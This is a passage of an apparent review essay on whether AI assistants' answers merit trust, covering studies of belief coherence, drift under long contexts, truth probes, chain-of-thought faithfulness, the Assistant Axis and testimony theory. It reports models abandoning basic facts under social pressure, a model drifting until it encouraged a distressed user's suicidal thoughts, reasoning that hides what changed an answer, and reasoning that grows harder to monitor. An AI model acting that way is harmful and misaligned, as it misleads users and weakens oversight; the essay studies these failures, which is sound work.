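They showed the model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability of diabetes, p. They then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new probability. They also asked how likely those remaining measurements would be if the patient had diabetes (L₁) and if the patient did not (L₀). By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

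p* = L₁p / (L₁p + L₀(1 − p))

For example, if p is 30% and the new measurements are three times as likely in a diabetic as in someone without diabetes, p* is about 56%. A model that raises its estimate to 90% has moved too far to be consistent with its own earlier answers, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

The average squared gap between the new probability and p* was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent model. The paper's abstract gives 30% as the largest average difference, which can also be right because squaring gives large gaps more weight. In every model except GPT-4o, the probability after all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the probability after only some of them.

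Pal and colleagues also checked whether models act on their stated beliefs. They took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained each model's probability, showed it the market's probability and asked it to place a bet. A model that puts the chance at 55% when the market's probability is 45% should bet on yes. No model bet in the direction of its own belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more than half the time.

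The models' bets apparently reflected a fairly stable estimate, but not the one that each model had given when asked. The bets weren't random, since each model mostly bet the same way when the researchers changed the goal from maximising expected winnings to a more cautious one. Ignorance of betting can't explain the mismatch, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin at unfair odds.

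### Why the studies disagree

The evidence is mixed on whether progress explains the difference. The two studies have no model in common, and most of Smolin and Wilder's are newer. More capable models did better in Smolin and Wilder's tests, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a strong correlation (0.906) between the logarithm of a model's size and how closely its updates followed Bayes' rule, although all the models it tested changed their probabilities too little. But in Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, one of the smallest models came closest to the rule and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst.

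GPT-4o also did much better in another study. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude an experiment that had compared people's revised probabilities with those implied by their own earlier answers. The models were not perfect but, like the people, they were accurate on the whole. In another of the paper's experiments, however, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning it treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. How coherent the model appears evidently depends on the task.

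How researchers ask may matter more than the model's age. In the diabetes test, models had to reply with a single letter, and Pal and colleagues took the probability of that letter as the degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before every answer. Reasoning seems to help a lot. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models often violated the standard axioms of rational choice but did so less when they reasoned more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models updated poorly without reasoning and came much closer to the ideal with it.

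Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from how they extracted the models' confidence. Their test also depends on the chance that a diabetic patient would have exactly these measurements, which even a doctor who is good at diagnosing diabetes might estimate poorly.

The mismatch between the models' bets and their own probability estimates is harder to explain away. It remained when the models analysed a question and stated their probability in words. Seeing the market's figure might have led a model to revise its estimate, but a bettor who moves part of the way towards the market should still bet on the same side, but with less money. Random variation could have pushed some estimates across the market's figure, but it would not make a model bet against its own estimate most of the time.

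The studies also set different standards. Smolin and Wilder estimate from the data the level of belief at which a model answers yes to each question. A model that was told to act at 20% but always waited for 50% would be failing to follow instructions, but in a predictable way, and their main score would not penalise it. Pal and colleagues compare each answer with the one that would be exactly right given the model's other answers.

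*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests whether models' probabilities are coherent, for example whether the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and whether two descriptions of the same event receive the same probability. Stronger models mostly passed when they gave all their probabilities in one conversation, but often failed when they gave them in separate ones. Suppose an assistant says in one conversation that there is a 30% chance that two drugs are dangerous together, and in another that there is an 80% chance that they are safe. Somebody who treated both figures as fair prices would pay 30p for a ticket worth £1 if the drugs are dangerous and 80p for a ticket worth £1 if they are safe. She would lose 10p either way, because the tickets cost £1.10 together and only one of them would pay out.

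Discrepancies of this size need not undermine Smolin and Wilder's predictions, because high-risk patients would still mostly rank above low-risk ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the related point that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not fully obey the rules of probability. The studies are therefore largely compatible. When strong models can reason and have all the evidence, their answers fit together only approximately, but well enough for an observer to predict one from the others. The evidence that models revise their answers properly is weaker.

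### Twenty questions without an object

Models may look more coherent within one conversation because they process everything said so far. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of twenty questions to explain how a model could give consistent answers without having chosen an object at the start.

In a guessing game, a person who plays fairly chooses an object first and then answers questions about it. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot which has agreed to "think of an object" instead makes each answer fit its previous ones, without having chosen an object. Each answer leaves fewer objects that fit them all, and when the player gives up, the chatbot names one of those that remain.

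If a player in a game of twenty questions can regenerate the chatbot's final reply, which reveals its object, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This wouldn't happen if it had chosen an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note a simple remedy, which is that the chatbot could write its choice in a note the player can't see.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, ran the game as an experiment. They gave a model ten numbers or named things, such as animals, and told it to pick one secretly. Another model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model there which item it had picked, so that the question could not affect the game. The table gives the share of turns on which the answer changed.

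| Model | Ten numbers | Ten named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

In nearly every game, the model's choice changed at least once, often without contradicting any answer it had given. The models ran at temperature zero, so sampling can't explain the changes. Switching on reasoning had mixed effects. In the number game, it raised DeepSeek's rate to 54% and lowered Claude's to 71%. The choice stayed fixed only when the text of the conversation stated it.

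A model can give inconsistent answers to some questions and still have commitments on others. Nothing in its training favours one of ten arbitrary numbers, but its training may strongly favour one answer about two common medicines. *From Drift to Coherence* also reports that when researchers asked models for a series of answers, their probabilities on multiple-choice questions shifted but became more stable as the series went on.

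The game gives a reason to discount consistency within a single conversation. If the woman's assistant says "safe" and then gives three supporting explanations, it may have produced them to fit the first answer. If she asks what it had assumed about her kidneys, it may supply the assumption on the spot, like the object at the end of the game. This doubt applies less to Smolin and Wilder's results because they put their questions in separate prompts, where a model could not see its earlier answers.

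### Basic facts under pressure

People protect some beliefs more than others. Someone who hears that a friend has moved house will update her address book, but if she hears a clever argument that 2 + 2 = 5, she will assume that it contains a mistake, even if she can't find it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) call the protected kind core beliefs. Many other beliefs depend on them, so giving one up would mean revising much else.

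They tested whether models protect five facts in this way: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose the fact about Madrid because it is less central but still well connected to other facts. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

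Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then kept pressing the model without offering any evidence for the claim. They appealed to trust and friendship, questioned whether a language model can know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions and criticised how it argued. They counted a model as yielding if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

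All the older models yielded, usually within three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on the older ones, and explained what was wrong with the argument. In an earlier account of the experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held firm on all five facts. In the later version, these models also yielded after further rounds of pressure.

Sokol and colleagues ran each test five times and counted a fact as unprotected if the model yielded even once. A model with only a 20% chance of yielding in each run would fail this test about two times in three. The results therefore show that these models can be talked out of basic facts, but not how often this would happen. The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently, with conversations both stopping when the model yielded and always continuing for 20 turns.

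Counting suspended judgement together with endorsement may make the result look worse than it is. A philosophy student who has discussed scepticism for an hour might admit that she can't prove the Moon landings happened and still believe that they did. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations, and they accept that a model might be playing along without saying so. They rightly conclude only that the five facts were not protected in every conversation, which is evidence against treating them as core beliefs of these models under the conditions tested. This does not establish that the models have no core beliefs.

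A supplementary test suggests that a model's resistance to pressure may depend on its persona, the character in which it answers. Sokol and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly and then pressed it on whether the Moon landings happened. It eventually stopped affirming that they did and, when pushed for a figure, gave a probability of 50%. They take this to mean that its usual firmness came from constraints on its behaviour rather than a settled view of the world.

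That is a lot to infer from one model and one fact. The model suspended judgement only after long pressure, and it did not call the landings fake. GPT-5.2 later yielded without the friendly instruction too, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed. Its effect still deserves a proper test, because companies often make their assistants friendly through instructions that users can't see.

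### Drift as text accumulates

Many users have long conversations with an assistant or give it long documents to read. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a model's opinions. They asked the model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, and then asked the question again.

After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 55% of the questions. When the other model tried to persuade it, the figure was as high as 73%. The corresponding figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 25% and 27%. GPT-5's answers moved by about 30 points on average on a 100-point scale of agreement, so its changes of position were not just small shifts across the midpoint.

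Reading had a smaller effect. The models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed its position on 27% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. The changes were mostly smaller when the models searched for material themselves.

*The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), an article by Jiayi Geng, a co-author of the study, describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the 80,000 words. In the study, the model only read the words as part of the conversation, and the article adds that the effect needs no change to the model's parameters. The difference matters to users because retraining would change the model for everyone, whereas a text in one conversation affects only that conversation, unless the assistant has a memory that carries the material into later ones.

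The models' opinions moved towards whichever side they had just read, becoming more conservative after conservative texts and more progressive after progressive ones. A change of opinion after reading isn't necessarily a fault, since people read political philosophy partly to have their minds changed. But this pattern should worry users, because an assistant's opinion may depend on which document they happened to upload first.

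Stated opinions were also an imperfect guide to actions. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's choices changed in 40% of cases and its stated positions in 25%. GPT-5's choices changed in 41% of cases and its stated positions in 55%. In longer conversations, the stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while the choices kept changing.

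All these questions concern morals, safety or politics, so the results don't apply directly to drug interactions, where the evidence usually favours one answer. Some evidence suggests that long exchanges also harm reasoning about matters of fact. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed models through repeated games where each round gave them new information. One measure of how well their updates matched Bayes' rule, taken from the models' internal states, fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round.

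### When an answer should change

Consistency is valuable only when the answer is right. If the woman mentions that she has kidney disease, her assistant should reconsider, because repeating "safe at normal doses" would be more consistent but more dangerous. If she only asks "Are you sure?", she has given it no new evidence, so it should keep a correct answer, though it might use the question as a chance to check for a mistake.

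Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers to four sets of questions, sometimes just by asking the model to look again and sometimes by calling the answer incorrect. On average, each of the seven models kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. GPT-4o kept 77% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answers more often, keeping 61% of the right ones and 27% of the wrong ones.

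These results bear on Pritchard's argument from chatbots' retractions. The models withdrew many true statements, which suggests a tendency to agree, but they withdrew false ones more readily, so their responses depended partly on whether the answer was right.

If a model keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones when challenged, a user could challenge every answer and trust those the model keeps. How well this works depends on the subject. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 79% of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, though the second figure is based on only about 20 mistakes in 1,000 questions. On graduate-level science, it kept 43% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, so keeping an answer was no sign that it was right. GPT-4o rarely changed its answers when predicting what a piece of code would do, and it kept 87% of its wrong ones.

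The obscure factual questions in SimpleQA are perhaps closer to a question about a rare pair of drugs. GPT-4o answered 35% of them correctly. When challenged, it kept 57% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A user who believed every answer it kept would have been right only about 51% of the time, though that is considerably better than 35%.

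## What can be seen inside the system

Looking inside an assistant might be a better way to judge it than challenging it to see which answers it keeps. If somebody could show that the assistant had recalled the right facts about both medicines and drawn the right conclusion from them, the woman would seem to have a much stronger reason to believe its answer of "safe".

### Whether an explanation justifies an answer

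Durán, who prefers to judge algorithms by external signs of reliability, states the rival view as a definition. On this view, transparency justifies a person in believing an output if

- somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and
- the person has reason to believe that this really was the path.

One of his examples is LIME, a program that explains a classifier's prediction by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar cases. If a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and that the lack of fatigue counted against it.

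The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a program that explains an opaque algorithm is usually opaque too. Suppose such a program draws a heat map over a photograph of a mole, and a doctor concludes that the algorithm relied on the mole's shape and colour. The program may have left out variables that the algorithm used, and the doctor can't see whether it has. She would need an explanation of the program, and then an explanation of that. Durán and Jongsma (2021) conclude in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that transparency only moves the problem from the algorithm to the program that explains it.

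This is a good argument against taking explanations at face value, but people can test them. Early astronomers could check a telescope by pointing it at a ship that would soon be close enough to see with the naked eye. Engineers can build a classifier that they know relies on colour, run P on it and see whether P reports colour. Passing such tests gives P a track record, so the doctor can rely on it without seeing how it works. Looking inside a system therefore doesn't replace a track record, because the tool used to look inside needs one.

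Durán also objects that an explanation may answer the wrong question. Wu and Zhang could have worked out which facial features their "criminal" classifier relied on, but he thinks it would be circular to justify its verdicts by pointing to the features that produced them. That seems right, but explanations may still be better at exposing bad answers than at justifying good ones. Knowing the features could have given people a reason to disbelieve the verdicts, since no criminologist thinks that the curve of a mouth makes someone a criminal.

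Ferrario and Loi (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On their account, an explanation supports trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor the system less. They doubt that explanations do this for a doctor using a medical AI. An explanation doesn't make the algorithm more accurate, and testers can measure its accuracy without one. A doctor who studies the explanation of every result is also monitoring the system more closely.

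But explanations may help a patient to trust the doctor and the system as a pair. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about a photograph of a skin lesion. The AI is usually more accurate than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. Then a heat map shows that the AI had relied on pixels far from the lesion, and she follows her own judgement. The patient can trust the pair partly because the doctor is willing to overrule the AI.

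Unlike the dermatologist, the woman with the two medicines couldn't recognise a bad explanation. A pharmacist using the same assistant might notice, for example, that it had confused two drugs with similar names. Ferrario and Loi's point that tests make explanations unnecessary is weaker for a general assistant, because nobody will test it on most rare pairs of drugs. For those pairs, it would help to know that the system works out interactions from what each drug does in the body rather than imitating typical answers.

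### Reading truth from activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. To make a truth probe, they run the model on many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru". They record the activations h at one layer and look for weights w and a constant b such that

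score = w · h + b

is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If h contained only two numbers, each statement would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the probe would be the straight line that best separated the true points from the false ones. The weights w give the direction at right angles to that line. In a real model h contains thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same.

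If a probe works, the activations contain information about truth. It doesn't follow that the model believes anything, because it might never use that information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a pattern inside a model a belief:

- accuracy: the pattern tracks the truth
- use: the model's behaviour depends on the pattern
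- coherence: its readings for different statements fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as probable
- uniformity: the same pattern works across subjects

Some researchers argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, since a model may contain many roughly coherent patterns. A pattern that is uniform across subjects also has practical value, because researchers could use it to read a model's beliefs about a new subject, such as rare drug interactions, for which they had no labelled examples to train another probe.

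Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, the researchers steered the models, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations as the model runs:

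h′ = h + αw

Steering reliably changed what the models did, so the directions were more than a by-product. Probes trained on varied material also found directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard were particularly encouraged by the results for single heads and conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. One is minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays roughly the role that beliefs play.

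For the woman's purposes, the moderate result matters as much as the good ones, because this ground for trust requires consistent commitments and these representations are only partly consistent. An inspector who looked up the model's reading for "these drugs are safe together" couldn't assume that it would be consistent with the reading for "these drugs are dangerous together".

### What a probe has really found

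Early truth probes had more basic faults. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) tested two well-known methods and found that they failed to generalise even in very simple cases. For example, a probe trained on plain statements could fail on the same statements with "not" added.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces this failure to the choice of layer. Probes trained on the simplest facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. These probes may be detecting that "Madrid" and "Spain" belong together, a pairing found in both the true statement "Madrid is in Spain" and the false statement "Madrid is not in Spain". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

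Researchers still disagree about how widely a single truth direction applies. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that models have many truth directions, ranging from general ones to ones that work in a single domain. If so, a probe that works on statements about capital cities might be useless on statements about drugs. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) notes that a probe may fail in a new subject because of a flaw in the probe, in which case the failure doesn't show how widely the model can apply what it knows.

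A probe can also learn to detect the wrong thing. If the model follows its instructions in every training example, and the instructions always call for the true answer, the probe may learn to detect either the truth or whatever the instructions call for, and its score will be the same either way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that training on such examples cannot separate the two. If somebody later instructs the model to answer falsely, the probe may give the wrong reading, even though a better probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

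*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) measured how much a better design improves a truth probe. When models played characters who contradict the facts, a standard probe scored 0.628, close to chance. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the score to 0.900. Further changes, including training questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer, raised it to 0.981. In a separate test for confusion between lying and obeying instructions, the score went from 0.07 to 1.

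The gains are impressive, but the researchers designed both the probe and the tests. The result also casts doubt on older findings, because a small change in the probe's placement turned a near-failure into a success.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without a probe. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe the process as

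T, A = M(x, C)

The model takes a question and its context, and produces reasoning and an answer. The reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to the answer, even if it contains mistakes. Reasoning that is correct in every line can still be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without it.

Researchers can test whether an assistant's written reasoning is faithful by altering it. If the assistant still concludes "safe" after they reverse the step that supposedly led to that conclusion, the conclusion did not depend on that step. They can also plant a cue in the question. Suppose an assistant answers "dangerous" when asked about some drugs, but switches to "safe" when the question mentions that a professor thinks they are safe. If its reasoning discusses only liver enzymes, it has left out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

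The way developers train reasoning models gives some cause to doubt that the written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues describe the "verifiable rewards" behind DeepSeek-R1, in which a simple program checks the model's final answer and rewards a correct one. This encourages reasoning that helps the model reach right answers. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't penalise a model for misdescribing a step or leaving one out. Other developers reward each step separately, which can make the steps more accurate, but the model may not have relied on them.

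Wang and colleagues also cite several studies in which reasoning models invented facts more often than models that answer directly, including on the obscure questions in SimpleQA. They warn that an orderly argument makes an invented fact more convincing. Their survey only covers work up to June 2025, so these results may not hold for current models. The warning probably still applies, because the woman can't tell a sound paragraph about liver enzymes from an unsound one.

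A more capable model's reasoning isn't necessarily easier to inspect. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, had become harder to monitor.

### Asking the model why

The woman could also ask the assistant why it said "safe". Researchers can check this kind of self-report by giving a language model choices whose features they control. For example, they might have it choose between hundreds of pairs of imaginary treatments, each rated for effectiveness, side effects and cost. They fit a statistical model to its choices to estimate how much each rating affects them, then ask the language model which rating mattered most and compare its answer with the estimates.

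In tests of this kind, the statistical model predicts new choices well, so the language model isn't choosing at random. But the language model's own explanation identifies the main influence only some of the time. The mismatch remains when researchers reorder the prompt or use a different statistical model. It would mean little when two ratings affected a choice almost equally. Even so, language models seem to have only a limited ability to describe what drives their decisions.

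An unfaithful reason can still be useful. If the assistant tells the woman that the combination is safe because the first drug doesn't affect how the body breaks down the second, she can look that up and rely on the reference work instead of the assistant. The claim may be true and may settle her question, even if it had nothing to do with how the assistant reached its answer.

### Whose belief it would be

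Suppose a good probe found that the system represented "these two drugs are safe together" as true. If this is a belief, it might belong to the trained model, whose parameters are the same in every conversation, and so would still be there when the next user asked. It might belong only to the current conversation, since activations depend on everything said so far, in which case it could disappear when the conversation ended. Or it might belong to the persona in which the model answers.

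The idea that a persona could hold a belief comes from the view that language models simulate characters. A model writing lines for a medieval physician may represent bleeding as a cure for fever because the physician would believe it, and a probe might then detect the physician's opinion.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and the reverse. Steering the model along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The paper suggests that the model's representations change as the conversation cues it to play a particular role.

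The redesigned probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* could still tell true from false while the model was playing a fact-denying character, so information about what was true must have remained in the activations. Some of the reversals during conversations might therefore come from faults in the probes. A probe that had learned to detect what the role calls for would reverse its readings even if the model had kept that information. Nobody has shown that this explains those results, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that it could happen.

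Well-known facts probably belong to the trained model, because the conversation study found that generic information mostly kept its status. Only information about the conversation's topic tended to change status. The woman's conversation is about the safety of her two medicines, so the status of that information could change.

### The Assistant Axis

Developers train a model to play a particular character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

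The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive. They instructed the models to play each role in five different ways and put the same 240 questions to each version, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged which responses expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those responses to get a single point for each role in the model's space of activations. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

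They then looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. The main one ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 in how the roles lined up along it. The default assistant lay near one end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

a = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average over the other roles)

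This direction was close to the one derived from the roles. Gemma also had nearly the same main directions before post-training, so the space of characters apparently comes from the text developers first train the model on. Post-training then moves the model to one region of that space.

The models are held only loosely at the assistant end. Practical questions, coding and well-defined tasks kept them close to it, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. When researchers deliberately steered models away from the assistant end, the models became readier to take on other identities, and with stronger steering they often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

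To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations leave their normal range along the axis. If a has length 1 and τ is the lower limit, the rule amounts to

h′ = h + (τ − h · a)a whenever h · a < τ

Capping moves the activations back to the limit and leaves every other direction unchanged. It reduced harmful and bizarre responses, including those that attackers provoked by giving a model another persona, without making the models less capable. It also prevented the outcome in the conversation with the distressed user.

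A plain question about two medicines should keep a model near the assistant end of the axis, but a frightened message from someone who has already taken both might not. The axis only measures how closely a model resembles its usual character, and that character can be wrong about drugs. Differences between personas accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary responses, and Lu and colleagues think much of the rest concerns content and grammar. Capping is a way to keep the model in its usual character, and there is no evidence that it makes factual answers more accurate.

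### How much character the assistant has

A stable persona is a weaker candidate for the holder of an AI system's beliefs if it is thinly defined, and the blogger nostalgebraist argued in "the void" (2025) that the assistant persona is. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that post-training tells the assistant what its job is but gives it no biography, no lasting memory and no settled account of what it is, so the model has to fill the gap from its training data and the current conversation. Yazan cites earlier work in which asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activated internal features for robots, consciousness and entrapment, as if it were drawing on stories about AI.

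Yazan tested how stable the character's stated preferences are. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose which of two qualities a future update should improve, for all 496 pairs from a list of 32. The wording varied by whether improving one quality would reduce the other, whether the update was for the model or another AI, and whether the model or its developers would make the choice. On average, the models chose honesty in 84% of its comparisons and pride, the least chosen quality, in under 10%. Only 26 of 384 comparisons between wordings showed a statistically significant shift.

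The steady rankings are limited evidence of a settled character, because each quality took part in only 31 comparisons per wording and the test could reliably detect only large shifts. The individual choices were also less stable than the rankings. In nearly half of the pairs on which Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B gave a usable preference, the choice changed when the two options swapped places. Yazan asked every question in both orders and counted such pairs as ties, which kept the order from biasing the ranking. A ranking can therefore be steady even when many of the choices behind it depended on the order of the options.

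In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found better evidence of a lasting character inside a model. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features people can often interpret. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and it also wrote stories. The personas kept some of the features that produce typical assistant behaviour, such as repeatedly offering help. Characters in the stories had none of these features in the middle and later layers.

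So when the model plays a janitor, some of the assistant remains. The evidence is thin because the researchers identified only 15 such features across three layers, though they confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They also found a state of immersion that normally accompanies role-play and stories. Strong emotion from a user sometimes triggered this state in the ordinary assistant. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama entered it gradually over several turns, much as Lu and colleagues' models had.

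The assistant therefore seems to have a recognisable manner and some fairly steady values, which is more than the word "void" suggests. These may affect whether it admits doubt or tells the woman to ask a pharmacist, but its claims about the drugs have to come from the trained model or from documents it has looked up.

### Who can look inside

Durán and Jongsma follow the researcher Jenna Burrell in distinguishing opacity due to secrecy, to a lack of technical knowledge, and to the scale and complexity of machine learning. An ordinary user of a commercial assistant usually faces all three. She sees the answer, any reasons the assistant gives on request, and whatever written reasoning the company displays.

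Users may not notice how little they can see inside an AI system. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that most users know neither a chatbot's training data nor how its algorithm works, yet the conversation can flow so easily that they stop noticing the technology. The researchers think this ease can produce trust that the system hasn't earned.

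Outside researchers have the technical knowledge but can record activations only if a developer gives them access to the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues and Danilov and colleagues worked on models that anyone can download. Yazan ran Gemma and Qwen locally but had to question Claude and GPT through their providers' services. Results from open models are some evidence about closed ones, especially when they are similar across several companies' models, as they were for the Assistant Axis. They can't establish that a probe for medical facts would work on the assistant the woman uses, which has its own instructions, tools and updates.

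The developer can examine the exact version of the system she is using. But the system is complex, so the developer's engineers also depend on probes and explanations that need testing. She can't repeat their work, so if the company announced that it had found a stable and accurate representation of drug interactions inside its assistant, she would have to take its word for it.

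## The developer as the party that answers for the output

People often believe one another without checking anyone's track record. For example, a stranger asks a passer-by the way to the station and follows her directions. Some philosophers think the passer-by gives him a special kind of reason to believe her by taking responsibility for her claim. If they are right, the woman with the two medicines might have a reason to believe her assistant as long as somebody has taken responsibility for what it says, even if she can find out nothing about its accuracy or inner workings.

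### Giving one's word

Faulkner's *The Presumption of Assurance* (2021) describes the assurance theory of testimony as the view that a speaker who tells people something offers them something like a promise or guarantee that it is true. "Testimony" here covers anything that one person tells another. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran, one of the theory's main defenders, separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. A cough is evidence of a cold whether or not the person coughing wants anyone to know. Someone who says "I have a cold" takes responsibility for the truth of that claim, and for Moran this is what makes her words a reason to believe it.

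Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, supports the theory with an example. A woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him that it is noon. He slights her if he thinks this gives him no reason at all to believe it's noon, but not if he merely suspects that her watch is fast. If he had overheard her telling somebody else, he could have ignored her without slighting anyone. Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe her simply by recognising that she intends this. In return, she takes on part of the responsibility for his belief. If someone later challenges that belief, he may ask her for her reasons, and if she has none, she has wronged him.

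People can take responsibility for a guess. If the passer-by doesn't know where the station is, her willingness to answer for her directions doesn't make them correct. Critics therefore say that the relationship between speaker and hearer adds nothing, and that the hearer's real reason for trust is that people who give their word are usually right. Faulkner accepts that something has to connect trust with truth, and says that the connection comes from presumptions that must themselves be true. For someone who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together, an assurance is therefore only as good as whatever makes people who give assurances tend to be right. They may tend to be right partly because they suffer if they are wrong.

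In *How to be trustworthy*, Katherine Hawley argues that trustworthy people avoid having unfulfilled commitments. On her account, someone who asserts something promises to speak truthfully and, in the same act, keeps or breaks that promise. Keeping it requires the competence to get things right as well as sincerity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a man who regularly brings too much food to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but if the man eats everything one day, he hasn't betrayed the colleague, because he never committed himself to feeding him.

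Hawley's chapter *Trustworthiness* makes clear that motives don't matter on this account. A company that keeps its commitments purely for profit can therefore be trustworthy. So can one that makes hardly any commitments, though that is less reassuring. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a "clean-hands" vice in people who always hedge, offer only to try, and volunteer no information for fear of getting it wrong. A developer that warns users to check everything its assistant says does something similar. It breaks no promise if the answer about the medicines is false, but it gives the woman little to trust. Hawley also thinks that work and friendship can oblige people to take on further commitments, and a company that advertises its assistant for health questions has arguably taken some on, regardless of the small print.

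### Whether the assistant can give its word

Pritchard denies that an assistant can earn interpersonal trust by writing "I promise", because an informant who merits such trust must at least believe what she tells people. A liar who accidentally tells the truth has still betrayed the person who trusted her. Pritchard regards belief as a minimal demand. A car salesman who meets it and says nothing false can still betray a customer's trust by letting her misunderstand the condition of the car. In Pritchard's view an assistant can't meet even this demand, because it doesn't understand the language it produces and so can neither believe nor disbelieve anything.

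Mendozza and Søgaard concluded from their probes that models can have beliefs, though this is disputed. Even if a model believed what it said, that would not be enough to count as giving its word, since people often believe things they decline to answer for.

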